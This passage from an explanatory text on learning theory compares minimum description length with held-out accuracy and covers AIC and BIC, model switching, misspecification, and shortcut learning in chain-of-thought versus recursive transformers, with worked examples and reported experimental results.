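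This supports the claim that structure matters for learning, but Lehman and Stanley chose variations that suited the orderly networks. They note that asymmetric data, or too large a change of slope, can destroy the advantage. Which of two networks with the same outputs is better therefore depends on what they will have to learn next.

### The case for accuracy

Held-out accuracy is easy to check and does not depend on a choice of code. If a learner tests one predictor on m new cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error exceeds its held-out error by at most

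√(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

This is the Occam bound for rules that make mistakes, without the description-length term. With 10,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, even for a network with a billion weights. The Occam bound gave 6.0 points for a 100-bit rule scored on 10,000 training cases.

The bound applies to a predictor the learner chose before seeing the held-out cases. If the learner instead compares N predictors on those cases and keeps the best, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ). For 1,000 predictors, the margin rises to 2.2 points. This is the Occam bound with a code that gives every predictor the same length, log₂ N bits.

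The guarantee also assumes that the held-out cases come from the distribution in which the predictor will operate. Splitting a sample at random ensures only that the held-out part resembles the rest of the sample. Learners who know which environment each case came from can hold out a whole environment instead, but it may still differ from the one they will face. A comparison on ten labelled digits from the test environment would rank shape above colour more than 99.9% of the time, whereas a comparison on a million from the training pool would almost certainly rank colour first.

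## When description length and held-out accuracy choose different models

Minimum description length and held-out accuracy can choose different models even when new data come from the training distribution. For the coloured digits, once the sample has about 15 items, the pair of shape and colour is expected to have lower log loss than colour alone when both are fitted and tested on new digits from the same pool. But colour alone gives the shorter description until the sample has about 60 items, so between those sizes minimum description length chooses the abstraction that is expected to predict worse.

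### The price of a parameter

The thresholds differ because the two criteria penalise an extra parameter by different amounts. A learner that estimates a parameter from n items can expect to lose about 0.72/n bits more on each new item than one that knows the parameter's best value. The pair has two more parameters than colour alone, so it loses an extra 1.44/n bits per digit. Shape saves 0.098 bits per digit, which exceeds this loss once n is above about 15. This threshold is rough because the approximation assumes a large sample.

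AIC estimates held-out loss from the training data. Fitting parameters to chance patterns in the sample lowers the total training loss by about 0.72 bits per parameter and raises the total loss on a fresh sample of the same size by about the same amount. AIC corrects for both effects by adding 1.44 bits per parameter to the training loss.

The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) instead adds ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, as the simple version of MDL does. This penalty is about 5 bits at n = 1,000 and exceeds AIC's for any sample of eight or more items.

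MDL penalises parameters more heavily because it adds up the losses over the whole sample. A prequential forecaster, which predicts each item from the earlier ones, loses about 0.72/i bits per parameter on the ith item, and over n items these losses add up to about ½ log₂ n. The description length therefore includes the losses from poor early forecasts, whereas held-out loss depends only on how well the forecaster predicts after seeing the whole sample.

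### Finding the true model or predicting well

Suppose a learner tosses a coin 100 times and must choose between a model in which the coin is fair and one in which its bias is unknown. AIC favours the unknown bias if fitting it saves more than 1.44 bits, which requires at least 58 heads or 58 tails. BIC requires a saving of 3.3 bits, which takes at least 61 heads or 61 tails. With 60 heads, AIC therefore selects the model with unknown bias, while BIC selects the fair coin.

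If the coin is fair, AIC wrongly rejects the fair model in about 13% of such samples, and BIC in about 3.5%. As the number of tosses grows, AIC's error rate settles near 16%, while BIC's falls towards zero. Statisticians call a criterion *consistent* if the probability that it selects the smallest true model approaches 1. BIC and MDL are usually consistent, but AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation often are not.

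Now suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.55. A forecaster who treats it as fair has an expected excess loss of 0.0072 bits per toss, while one who estimates the bias from n tosses has an excess loss of about 0.72/n. Fitting therefore gives better forecasts after about 100 tosses. On average, AIC switches to the fitted model at about the same point, but BIC switches only after about 530 tosses. Just before BIC switches, the fair model's excess loss is about five times the fitted model's.

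Grünwald and Roos report a 2005 theorem by Yang that no method can entirely avoid this trade-off. Every consistent method must predict slightly worse than the best possible method in some situations, and averaging the forecasts of several models does not remove the problem. The coin example suggests that this is because a consistent method must require stronger evidence for an extra parameter as the sample grows, so there is always some bias that it will usually miss but that noticeably affects the forecasts.

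### Switching between models

In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) give a simple explanation for why Bayesian and MDL forecasts improve slowly. They encoded Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with two models, one that predicts each character from the previous one and another that uses the previous two. If the book used 50 different characters, the first model would have 2,450 free parameters and the second 122,500.

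The simpler model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its total description length is about 40,000 bits shorter. The richer model predicts better from then on, but its total does not become the shorter one until about character 310,000. A learner who chose by total description length would use the worse model for those 210,000 characters, losing an average of 0.19 bits on each. Van Erven and colleagues call this the *catch-up phenomenon*. They describe both models as very crude, but say the same pattern occurs with more realistic ones.

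Their remedy is a code that allows for a change of model partway through the data. For two models, Grünwald and Roos write it as

p(x₁…xₙ) = Σᵢ π(i) · p₁(x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · p₂(xᵢ…xₙ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁).

The sum averages over every point i at which the forecaster could switch from the first model to the second, with weight π(i). If π(i) = 1/(i(i + 1)), switching at character 100,000 adds at most about 33 bits to the description, which is negligible beside the 40,000 bits it saves.

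Van Erven and colleagues present the switching code as resolving the conflict between AIC and BIC, while Grünwald and Roos say more cautiously that it "almost" does. Model selection with the code is consistent, and its predictions are worse than those of AIC-type methods by at most a factor of order log log n, instead of log n. For a million items, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6, using natural logarithms. Yang's theorem still holds, but the remaining loss is small.

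### The marginal likelihood and the current forecast

Bayesians often compare models by their *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a model gives to all the data after averaging over its parameter values:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) w(θ) dθ,

where w is the prior distribution over the parameters. Minus its logarithm is a description length, equal to the model's total prequential log loss.

This total can differ greatly between models that now make nearly the same forecasts. Suppose a learner measures a quantity 100 times, with noise of variance 1, and the measurements average 3. Two models differ only in their prior for the unknown mean, which has a standard deviation of 10 in one model and 10,000 in the other. The narrower prior gives a description about 10 bits shorter, so a Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two models would now consider the first about 1,000 times more probable.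 But the two models predict 2.9997 and 3.0000 for the next measurement.

Almost all of the 10 bits come from the first measurement, which the wide prior predicts very poorly. If the learner counts only the losses on the other 99, the difference nearly disappears. Grünwald and Roos recommend treating the first few items similarly for models whose complexity would otherwise be infinite.

The first measurement is evidence about which prior suited the data, which matters to someone who will have to learn again from a few measurements but is irrelevant to someone who wants the best forecast after 100. The marginal likelihood can also favour the model with worse current forecasts, as it does for *Dorian Gray* between characters 100,000 and 310,000.

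### The true degree of a polynomial

Nannen uses polynomials to argue that the true model does not always predict best. He generated 100 training points from a polynomial of degree 4, added noise of variance 1, fitted polynomials of different degrees, and tested them on 3,000 more points. The mean squared test error was 3.4 for degree 4 but below 1.3 for every degree from 6 to 18, with a minimum of 1.04 at degree 8. With other training samples of the same size, the best degree ranged from 6 to 8.

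These figures are hard to accept. A degree-4 polynomial has five coefficients, and fitting them to 100 points by ordinary least squares should give a test error of about 1.05, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. Higher-degree polynomials can also represent the true curve, so on average their extra coefficients can only make predictions worse. Nannen rules out inaccurate algorithms as the cause, but an error of 3.4 suggests a problem with the fitting.

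The general claim is still correct. Each coefficient fitted to 100 points adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error. If leaving out the degree-4 term adds less than that, a cubic will predict better on average than a polynomial of the true degree. As with the slightly biased coin, a real effect can be too small to be worth estimating from the available data.

Many problems have no true degree to find. Nannen also fitted polynomials to 300 noisy points from a curve that is not a polynomial, generated by a chaotic system called the Lorenz attractor. Test error was lowest at degree 43, where it was 2.7, compared with 18 for a constant, and it rose steeply from degree 44. With more data, a higher degree would probably have been best. Van Erven and colleagues note that when models can approximate the truth ever more closely without containing it, predictions chosen by AIC and leave-one-out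 cross-validation often improve at the best possible rate as the sample size n grows. MDL and BIC can be slower by a factor of order log n.

The criteria can also agree. Gao, Li and Vitányi used MDL in *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity* to choose how finely a handwriting recogniser should sample pen strokes, and how many hidden units a network should use to model a robot arm. In both cases, the choice matched the setting that performed best in tests.

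### Prediction and inference as goals of science

Philosophers have debated whether prediction should be the goal of model selection. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended AIC as the right way to measure the simplicity of a scientific theory. Their goal was predictive accuracy, which they defined as the expected log-likelihood of new data from the same source. Because AIC does not use prior probabilities, they also took its success as evidence against Bayesian accounts of science.

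Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, reply that inferring the most probable theory is at least as important a goal. They defend *minimum message length* (MML), a Bayesian relative of MDL developed by Chris Wallace. MML uses explicit prior probabilities and chooses the theory that allows the shortest two-part message.

Dowe and colleagues illustrate the difference between the goals with a weather forecast. Tomorrow's maximum will be 20°C if a cold front arrives early, which has a probability of 40%, and 30°C otherwise. A forecast of 26°C has the lowest expected squared error, although the temperature will almost certainly not be 26°C. The forecast most likely to be right is 30°C. They recommend 26°C when the penalty for an error is proportional to its size, but 30°C has the lower expected penalty in that case too, so the example depends on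 squaring the errors.

A stronger example is the Neyman-Scott problem, in which a scientist measures each of many objects twice. Each object has its own unknown mean, but the measurement noise has the same variance σ² for all of them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of this variance, which AIC uses, converges to σ²/2 as the number of objects grows, because a mean estimated from only two measurements is always too close to them. MML converges to the correct value, σ².

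The best variance for predicting a third measurement of an object is 3σ²/2, because the average of the first two has an error variance of σ²/2 and the new measurement adds its own variance of σ². Forecasting with σ² instead loses 0.07 bits per measurement, and forecasting with σ²/2 loses 0.65 bits. The best estimate of the noise variance and the best variance for forecasting differ even with unlimited objects, and AIC gives neither.

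Dowe and colleagues also cite an unpublished test in which Wallace used AIC and MML separately to choose the degree of a polynomial fitted to only ten noisy points from a wave-shaped curve. Wallace repeated this 1,000 times and measured how far each chosen polynomial was from the true curve.

| Result over 1,000 samples | MML | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.19 | 15.8 |
| Median squared error | 0.12 | 0.80 |
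| Largest squared error | 3.0 | 771 |
| Times choosing degree 0 or 1 | 255 | 0 |
| Times choosing degree 8 | 10 | 154 |

A few very bad fits dominate AIC's mean error, but its median error is also more than six times MML's. AIC's penalty is derived for samples that are large compared with the number of parameters. A degree-8 polynomial has nine coefficients, and fitting them to ten points of pure noise typically removes about nine-tenths of the variance. This lowers the training loss by about 17 bits, while AIC adds a penalty of only 13 bits.

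These results weaken the case for AIC more than the case for predictive accuracy. Wallace scored MML and AIC by how well they predicted, the standard Forster and Sober proposed. MML, though designed for inference, predicted more accurately because it guarded better against overfitting. The two methods gave similar results when noise was low and samples were large. Not every short-description method shares MML's advantage, since Nannen reports that Rissanen's original MDL formula did rather poorly on small samples.

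### When every model is wrong

The consistency of BIC and MDL matters only if one of the candidates is true. When none is, which is called *misspecification*, the natural goal is to find the candidate closest to the truth. Grünwald and Roos describe a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford in which MDL fails to do this. There are infinitely many candidate models, all wrong, and one is closest to the truth and predicts best by several measures. MDL still tends to select a worse model, however large the sample.

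The models in that result were artificial, but in 2017 Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression. With finitely many models, MDL eventually selects the best one, but it may choose very bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. De Heide found the problem in some real data sets.

The failure involves the bound on lucky compression. A rival model has a probability of at most 2^(−K) of encoding the data in at least K fewer bits than the true model. If no candidate is true, a rival may save that many bits over the best candidate with a higher probability.

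Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two models, which give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.9. The 0.2 model is closer to the truth, with an average loss of 1.32 bits per new toss compared with 1.74. But if ten tosses give seven heads, the 0.9 model gives a description 6.2 bits shorter. If the 0.2 model were true, the 0.9 model would have a lead at least this large in at most 1.4% of samples. With the fair coin, it does in 17%. The 0.2 model will give the shorter description in the long run, but if the list of candidates is infinite, then at every sample size it may contain a new model that gives a shorter description by chance.

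One remedy is to give the data less weight. Grünwald and van Ommen raise every likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, which multiplies the bits used for the data by η. This leads to the same choice of model as multiplying the complexity penalty by 1/η. In the coin example, setting η to 0.15 reduces the misleading lead from 6.2 bits to 0.9 and restores a version of the bound. But if there is a true model, the learner will be slower to recognise it.

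The right value of η depends on how the models are wrong. Standard Bayesian and MDL methods cannot learn it from the data, so Grünwald and van Ommen developed a separate procedure, the Safe Bayesian algorithm. The algorithm is for Bayesian codes, but Grünwald and Roos say later research suggests it should also work for MDL more generally.

Held-out testing works even when none of the candidate models is true. It estimates each fitted model's loss directly, so with few candidates and enough new data it will find the best predictor among them. With a small sample, it can still pick the wrong model. If the learner had compared the two coin models on ten held-out tosses, seven heads would have misled it in the same way.

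### A counting rule that training loss does not favour

Minimising description length can also select an exact rule when an approximation scores better on standard training objectives. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies a simple artificial language in which each string is some number n of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". The probability of each n is 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ, so short strings are much more common than long ones.

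They built a small LSTM by hand. An LSTM is a type of neural network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. In this one, the memory stores the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the network gives the correct probability for every next symbol in a string of any length. They then trained networks of the same size in the usual way, with 3,360 combinations of settings, and chose the one with the lowest validation loss.

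The longest string in the chosen network's training sample had n = 21. The network handled every string correctly up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. On all strings up to n = 1,500, it predicted 77.3% of the fully determined symbols correctly, compared with 100% for the hand-built network.

The table compares the lowest scores that Lan and colleagues found near each network. L1 and L2 are standard penalties on the absolute values and squares of a network's weights. Both penalties are multiplied by 0.1 here.

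| Training objective (lower is better) | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Log loss with L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| Log loss with L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Log loss does not distinguish between the two networks, and both weight penalties strongly favour the trained one. Only MDL favours the hand-built network. Another network, trained without early stopping, had a slightly lower training loss of 0.357 but predicted only 65% of the determined symbols correctly.

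The objectives favour different networks because they measure simplicity differently. The hand-built network uses large weights, such as 127 and 254, which L1 and L2 penalise heavily. Lan and colleagues' code writes each weight as a fraction and counts the bits needed to encode the numerator and denominator. It encodes 127 in 19 bits, but 0.437 takes 41 because it is written as 437/1000. The trained network's weights are therefore smaller but take more bits to encode.

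Held-out data from the same source would not reveal the counting error in practice, because strings with n of 73 or more have a total probability of about 5 in a trillion. With enough ordinary strings, held-out log loss should still favour the hand-built network slightly, because its probabilities match the source and the trained network's are a little wrong at the start of each string. The sharp conflict is therefore between MDL and the usual training objectives. MDL and held-out log loss both favour the hand-built network, but MDL separates the two networks far more clearly.

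Whether MDL selects a network that counts also depends on the amount of data. A model that ignored the number of a's would need about 2 extra bits per string to encode the number of b's separately. Over 950 training strings, counting saves about 1,950 bits, which can outweigh a fairly long description of the counting mechanism. Over 100 strings it saves only about 200 bits, and a network that does not count might have the shorter total description.

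In this experiment, Lan and colleagues compared MDL scores near networks they already had and did not train a network with MDL, so an inaccurate network with an even better score could exist elsewhere. Training with MDL is also difficult, because a small change to a weight can sharply change the length of its fraction, and ordinary gradient descent needs a smooth objective. In earlier work, Lan and other colleagues used evolutionary search instead and found networks that were correct for strings of any length in this language and several others.

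## Why the shortest rule that fits can fail on new data

Minimum description length favoured the network that counts exactly when tested on Lan and colleagues' language of a's and b's. With few training strings, however, it can favour a rule that does not count. Yang and colleagues show, with an equivalent language and a second example about graphs, how the shortest rule that fits the training data can fail on other data.

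### A list and a connectivity check

Suppose a learner must accept only strings of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set is every string of 0s and 1s with at most four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 are correct, so the rule "accept 01 and 0011" makes no mistakes. Listing two strings can take fewer bits than describing a procedure that counts. A learner that picks the shortest rule that fits the data may therefore choose the list, which rejects 000111 and every longer correct string.

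Training on more lengths would solve this problem, because the list would grow while the counting rule stayed the same length. If the training set included strings of up to 2m symbols, the list would contain m strings with m(m + 1) symbols in total, or 2,550 symbols for m = 50.

In the graph case, more data of the same kind would not help. Each input is a graph with two marked nodes. In the positive training cases, the graph is a single cycle and the marked nodes are opposite each other. In the negative cases, it is two separate cycles with one marked node on each. The intended rule is to accept a graph only if the marked nodes are opposite each other on the same cycle. But the simpler rule "accept if a path connects the marked nodes" gives the right answer on every graph of these two kinds. It wrongly accepts a cycle of ten nodes where the marked nodes are three steps apart.

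Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input but has a shorter description. Because the shortcut is shorter, the Occam bound gives it a smaller upper bound on error than the intended rule, but only on the training distribution.

### Hiding part of the input

Yang and colleagues study shortcuts in language models that solve problems step by step. In ordinary *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes all its steps into one text, called a trace, and can read the whole trace so far before writing the next token. A *recursive model* opens a fresh text for each subproblem, solves it there and passes back only the answer.

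For example, a model might have to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 6, and adding 1 gives 7. When a recursive model does the final addition, it can read the original expression and the 6, but not the 4. A chain-of-thought model can read all three.

An *observation function* Π describes what a predictor can read. It maps the full input x to the visible part Π(x), and applying it a second time has no further effect:

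Π(Π(x)) = Π(x).

Π returns the whole trace for a chain-of-thought model and the text of the current subproblem for a recursive model. For the coloured digits, Π could repaint every digit green, which hides the original colour and keeps the shape.

A rule p is *invariant* under Π on a training set if its answer to a training input never depends on the hidden part:

p(x) = p(x′) whenever x is a training input and Π(x) = Π(x′).

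The input x′ can be any input, including one from outside the training distribution. Invariance here describes a rule's answers, whereas an abstraction is invariant if its relation to the target stays the same across environments.

If the correct answer depends only on the visible part, an invariant rule that fits the training set must be right on every new input whose visible part occurred in training. A recursive model that has learned a subproblem will therefore solve it correctly inside any larger problem. This guarantee does not cover subproblems the model has never seen.

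### Lifted description length

A learner restricted to the visible part looks for a short rule g that reads Π(x). Applied to full inputs, this rule computes f(x) = g(Π(x)). The *lifted description length* of f is the length of the shortest g that works:

|f|_Π = min { |g| : f(x) = g(Π(x)) for every x }.

If f depends on anything hidden, no such g exists and the lifted length is infinite. The lifted length does not include the bits needed to describe Π. The restricted learner therefore starts with information about what to ignore that a learner with access to the full input would have to encode in its rule.

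A rule that reads the full trace need not take many bits to encode. Yang and colleagues prove that an idealised chain-of-thought transformer can reconstruct the current subproblem from the full trace and then apply the recursive model's rule, using only a constant number of extra layers and at most a constant factor more parameters. The Occam bound for the full-trace learner is therefore larger by roughly a constant factor, so reading the full trace does little statistical harm on the training distribution.

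### Why a shorter rule cannot be invariant

Reading everything can cost far more on other data. Suppose the correct answers depend only on Π(x), and let L be the smallest lifted length of any rule that fits the training set. Yang and colleagues prove that a rule f̂ that fits the training set and is strictly shorter than L cannot be invariant. The proof assumes that f̂ is invariant and derives a contradiction:

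1. For any training input x, the inputs x and Π(x) have the same visible part, because Π(Π(x)) = Π(x). Invariance therefore gives f̂(Π(x)) = f̂(x).
2. Since f̂(x) is the correct answer, the rule "apply f̂ to Π(x)" also fits the training set.
3. This new rule reads only the visible part, and f̂ can serve as its g. Its lifted length is therefore at most |f̂|.
4. No rule that fits has a lifted length below L, so L ≤ |f̂|. This contradicts the assumption that f̂ is shorter than L.

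For at least one training input x, then, f̂ gives the correct answer for x but the wrong answer for Π(x). It fails when a subproblem it answered correctly in training appears without its surroundings.

In the digits example, suppose that shape determines the label exactly, and that every high digit in training is red and every low digit green. The rule "guess 1 for red" might take 2 bits, while a program for recognising shape might take 10,000. Once Π has repainted the digits, a restricted learner can use only shape, so L is about 10,000 bits. The colour rule is much shorter than that, and the theorem correctly implies that it is not invariant. Repainting a red 7 green changes the rule's label from right to wrong.

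The theorem guarantees only one failure and gives no estimate of how common failures will be. A rule can also fail to be invariant without being shorter than L. In an example by Yang and colleagues, the full-input learner chooses a non-invariant 2-bit rule over an invariant 3-bit rule. The restricted learner can encode the invariant rule in 1 bit because it does not have to describe how to extract the visible part.

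If the training set also includes the visible part of every training input on its own, no rule that fits can be shorter than L. For the digits, this would mean adding a green copy of each red digit, and the colour rule would get the green copies wrong. Even with these copies, a learner could choose a rule that fails on the same digits in blue.

### Longer calculations

Yang and colleagues tested the two kinds of learner on arithmetic and logical expressions like the one above. Some of the functions call themselves repeatedly, so a short expression can produce a long trace. Each learner was a six-layer transformer with about 10.7 million parameters. Both trained on the same expressions, but one received the full traces and the other each subproblem separately.

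On test expressions from the training distribution, the restricted learner needed fewer examples to do well, but the full-trace learner caught up. Yang and colleagues then trained both learners only on expressions with traces of up to 595 tokens and tested them on expressions with longer traces. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct.

| Trace length as a multiple of 595 tokens | Current subproblem only | Full trace |
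|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Both learners scored 100% on traces below half the limit. On traces more than twice the limit, the full-trace learner was about as accurate as guessing a digit at random. Its accuracy also fell steadily when the test expressions were nested more deeply than the training ones.

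The restricted learner does worse on the longest traces partly because some test expressions contain subproblems longer than any in training, where the longest had 115 tokens. When Yang and colleagues excluded those expressions, accuracy in the last row rose from 76.4% to 85.0%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show the full-trace network relied on a shortcut. The networks learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and the full-trace network had no training on positions far beyond 595, so it might have failed there even if it had learned the right procedure. The restricted network rarely has this problem because each subproblem starts again from the first position.

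### Planted shortcuts

A second set of experiments avoids this difficulty by changing which cues are reliable rather than changing the length. Yang and colleagues built expressions in which a feature of the full trace always matched the answer during training. During testing, they broke this match and counted how often the full-trace learner still gave the answer the feature indicated.

In one construction, the expression was add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z stands for a long calculation with result z and all arithmetic is modulo 10. In training, Y was always z − z⁴, which made the final answer equal to z. For example, if z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A full-trace learner can get this answer by copying z from earlier in the trace. The restricted learner receives only the 1 and the 2 at the final step, so it has to add them. If Y changes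 to 5 at test, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

The other constructions used different features of the trace. Each row below uses 300 test expressions, and the sums keep only the last digit.

| Feature that matched the answer in training | Full trace: correct | Full trace: followed the shortcut | Current subproblem only: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an inner calculation | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
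| Hidden intermediate number | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions where an inner result was 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer's position was odd or even | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

While the features still matched the answers, the full-trace learner was right at least 99.7% of the time in every construction. Its later errors are not random, because guessing digits at random would follow the shortcut only about 10% of the time. In the last row, the answer is true or false and the shortcut is always wrong, so every error counts as following it. Random guessing would still follow the shortcut only 50% of the time there, well below the observed 90.3%.

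These experiments provide strong evidence that the full-trace networks learned the planted shortcuts, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary training data contain such shortcuts, because the planted feature matched the answer in every training example.

The restricted learner succeeded because its observation function, Π, hid the information that the shortcut needs. Yang and colleagues left out some variants in which the visible part revealed the hidden value, because the restricted learner could then learn the same shortcut. To choose a useful Π, someone has to know in advance which parts of the input are irrelevant. A programmer who breaks a calculation into subproblems has this knowledge, but a learner given only coloured digits and labels does not.

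### Simplicity bias in neural networks

The experiments also do not test the theorem directly. Yang and colleagues did not measure the description lengths of the rules the networks learned, and they trained the networks by gradient descent, which does not search for the shortest rule. The argument therefore depends on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find a simple rule among the many that fit.

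Researchers first used this tendency to explain why large networks generalise at all, but by 2020 some had begun to treat it as a cause of failure too. Yang and colleagues cite *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) among earlier work on how easy cues that are harmless on the training distribution can lead to errors on other distributions.

A linear predictor with two inputs shows how gradient descent can favour a shortcut. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and in training both colour and shape always match its sign. The colour signal is strong, with values of 10 and −10, while the shape signal is weak, with values of 1 and −1. The predictor outputs

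w₁ · colour + w₂ · shape.

If both weights start at zero and training minimises squared error, every step changes them in the ratio 10 to 1. They end at w₁ = 10/101 and w₂ = 1/101, which fit the training data exactly. When a test digit has the wrong colour, the output is (−100 + 1)/101 ≈ −0.98 times the correct label, so the predicted sign is wrong.

The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which use only shape, also fit the training data exactly, and they give correct answers on the test data. But the sum of their squares is 1, compared with 0.0099 for the weights that gradient descent finds, so by this measure the shape-only rule is about 100 times more complex.

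### Strong variation that does not matter

A strong but irrelevant signal can also dominate an abstraction learned without labels. *Principal component analysis* replaces many measurements with a few weighted combinations that keep as much of the variance as possible. The first component is the combination that linearly reconstructs the measurements with the smallest squared error.

Hong, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Contrastive Proxy Forests*, give a two-dimensional example in which this component is useless. The wanted quantity is L, with variance 1, and there are two measurements:

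- L + n, where n is independent noise with variance 1;
- s, an unrelated nuisance with variance 100.

With only the first measurement, the abstraction is L + n, which explains half the variance of L (R² = 0.5). The two measurements are uncorrelated and have variances of 2 and 100, so when both are available, the first principal component is s. It keeps 98% of the total variance but contains no information about L, so adding the second measurement reduces R² to zero.

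Principal component analysis keeps s because dropping it would make the reconstruction far less accurate. If both measurements are normally distributed, recording the nuisance s also takes ½ log₂ 50 ≈ 2.8 more bits than recording L + n to the same precision. However, how much a measurement varies does not show whether it is relevant.

Hong and colleagues prove a general version for data in which signal and nuisance combine linearly. If the nuisance varies in at least d directions unrelated to the signal, and its variance in each exceeds the signal's largest variance in any direction, then the first d principal components are all uncorrelated with the wanted factor. The same applies to the best linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In two dimensions, rescaling both measurements to unit variance would prevent the nuisance from having the larger variance.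 But if the nuisance affects many measurements at once, it can still dominate after rescaling.

A second view of the same case can identify the relevant part. If another instrument records L plus its own independent noise, also with variance 1, its readings have a correlation of 0.5 with the first measurement and zero with s. Hong and colleagues therefore use canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. Like contrastive learning, this method keeps only what the two views share, but here the discarded part is the nuisance.

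They tested the method on simulated medical records, where the factor to be recovered was a hidden property of the patient, such as frailty. As they increased the nuisance from zero to 16 times the strength of the shared signal, the R² for recovering the factor from principal components fell from 0.85 to 0.61. With their method it fell only to 0.72. The loss is smaller than the proposition's worst case because the records do not exactly meet its conditions and several components were used.

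### When the true model is the simplest

Choosing the simplest model that fits can also give the right answer on unfamiliar data. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* that the true model is typically the simplest one that fits, and prove that a learner can recover it when this is the case.

In their first experiment, Ge and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The training images showed circles that varied in background colour, circle colour and size, with two options for each. They covered four of the eight possible combinations, with 50,000 images of each. These were a starting combination and the three that differed from it in one attribute. The trained model produced accurate images of the four combinations missing from its training data.

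Their second experiment reduced the task to copying three numbers. They represented each combination as a point such as (0, 0, 1) and trained a small two-layer network on 400 points scattered around the same four combinations. With suitable initial weights and training settings, the network also correctly copied points near the other four.

Ge and colleagues trained networks to represent some of the many other functions that fit the same training points. These networks copied inputs near the four training combinations but were trained to give wrong outputs near the others, for example by swapping combinations or reversing every attribute. The sum of their squared weights was consistently larger than that of the network that copied everything. This supports the argument as it applies to these alternatives, but none of them was a likely shortcut that was simpler than the true function.

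Their theory measures simplicity by a function R(β) of the model's parameters β, such as the sum of their squares. The learner minimises

average log loss + λ R(β).

Ge and colleagues assume covariate shift, so the same true model describes the training and test distributions. They also assume that the true model has the smallest R of all the models with the lowest expected loss in training.

Suppose first that every rival has an R larger than the true model's by at least Δ. In a sample of n cases, chance can move each model's average loss away from its expected value by at most about B√(log n / n), where B is a constant, so it can favour a rival over the true model by at most about twice this amount. Ge and colleagues set λ to 8B√(log n / n)/Δ, which makes the rival's extra penalty at least 8B√(log n / n), so the learner chooses the true model. Its excess loss on the new distribution then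 shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Part of the bound is proportional to 1/Δ², so the bound is much weaker when a rival is nearly as simple as the true model.

This theorem requires the best-fitting models to be isolated points, but in neural networks they often form a continuous surface. For example, with a common type of unit, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function.

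A second theorem is meant for such surfaces. It assumes that any model whose R exceeds the true model's by a small amount Δ lies within a distance Δ^τ of the true model, where τ is at least 9. The rate is then 1/n^(1 − 2/(3τ)), which is about 1/n^0.93 for τ = 9 and approaches 1/n as τ grows.

However, this condition cannot hold on a continuous surface. The theorem also requires R to be smooth, so a small change in the parameters can change R by at most an amount roughly proportional to the size of that change. When Δ is small enough, moving the parameters by Δ⁹ therefore cannot change R by Δ. In an example that Ge and colleagues discuss, one parameter has no effect on the training data. Changing it from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum of squares by 0.01, but the condition would require the two models to be within 10⁻¹⁸ of each other. The first theorem is unaffected, but the second does not extend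 it to the continuous case.

### Whether the premise holds

A learner that picks the shortest rule that fits will find the true rule if it is shorter than every other rule that fits, and will miss it if another is shorter. Yang and colleagues and Ge and colleagues agree on this but disagree about which case is more typical. Ge and colleagues expect the true model to be the simplest, while Yang and colleagues expect a full trace to allow simpler alternatives.

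The difference probably comes from their training data. In the circle images, each attribute changes on its own at least once, so none can stand in for another. For the copying task, the four training combinations are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the only linear map that reproduces all four is the one that copies every input.

If the only training combinations were (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the three attributes would always agree. The linear map that fits this data with the smallest sum of squared weights would replace each number with the average of all three. Its nine weights are each 1/3, so their squares sum to 1, compared with 3 for the map that copies its input. The copying map also fits the training data, but the simpler averaging map turns (1, 0, 0) into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Yang and colleagues' planted shortcuts create the same situation, because two quantities agree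 throughout training and differ only at test.

Another reason Ge and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the original coloured digits is that the change from training to test in that dataset includes a concept shift, whereas the theorem assumes covariate shift alone.

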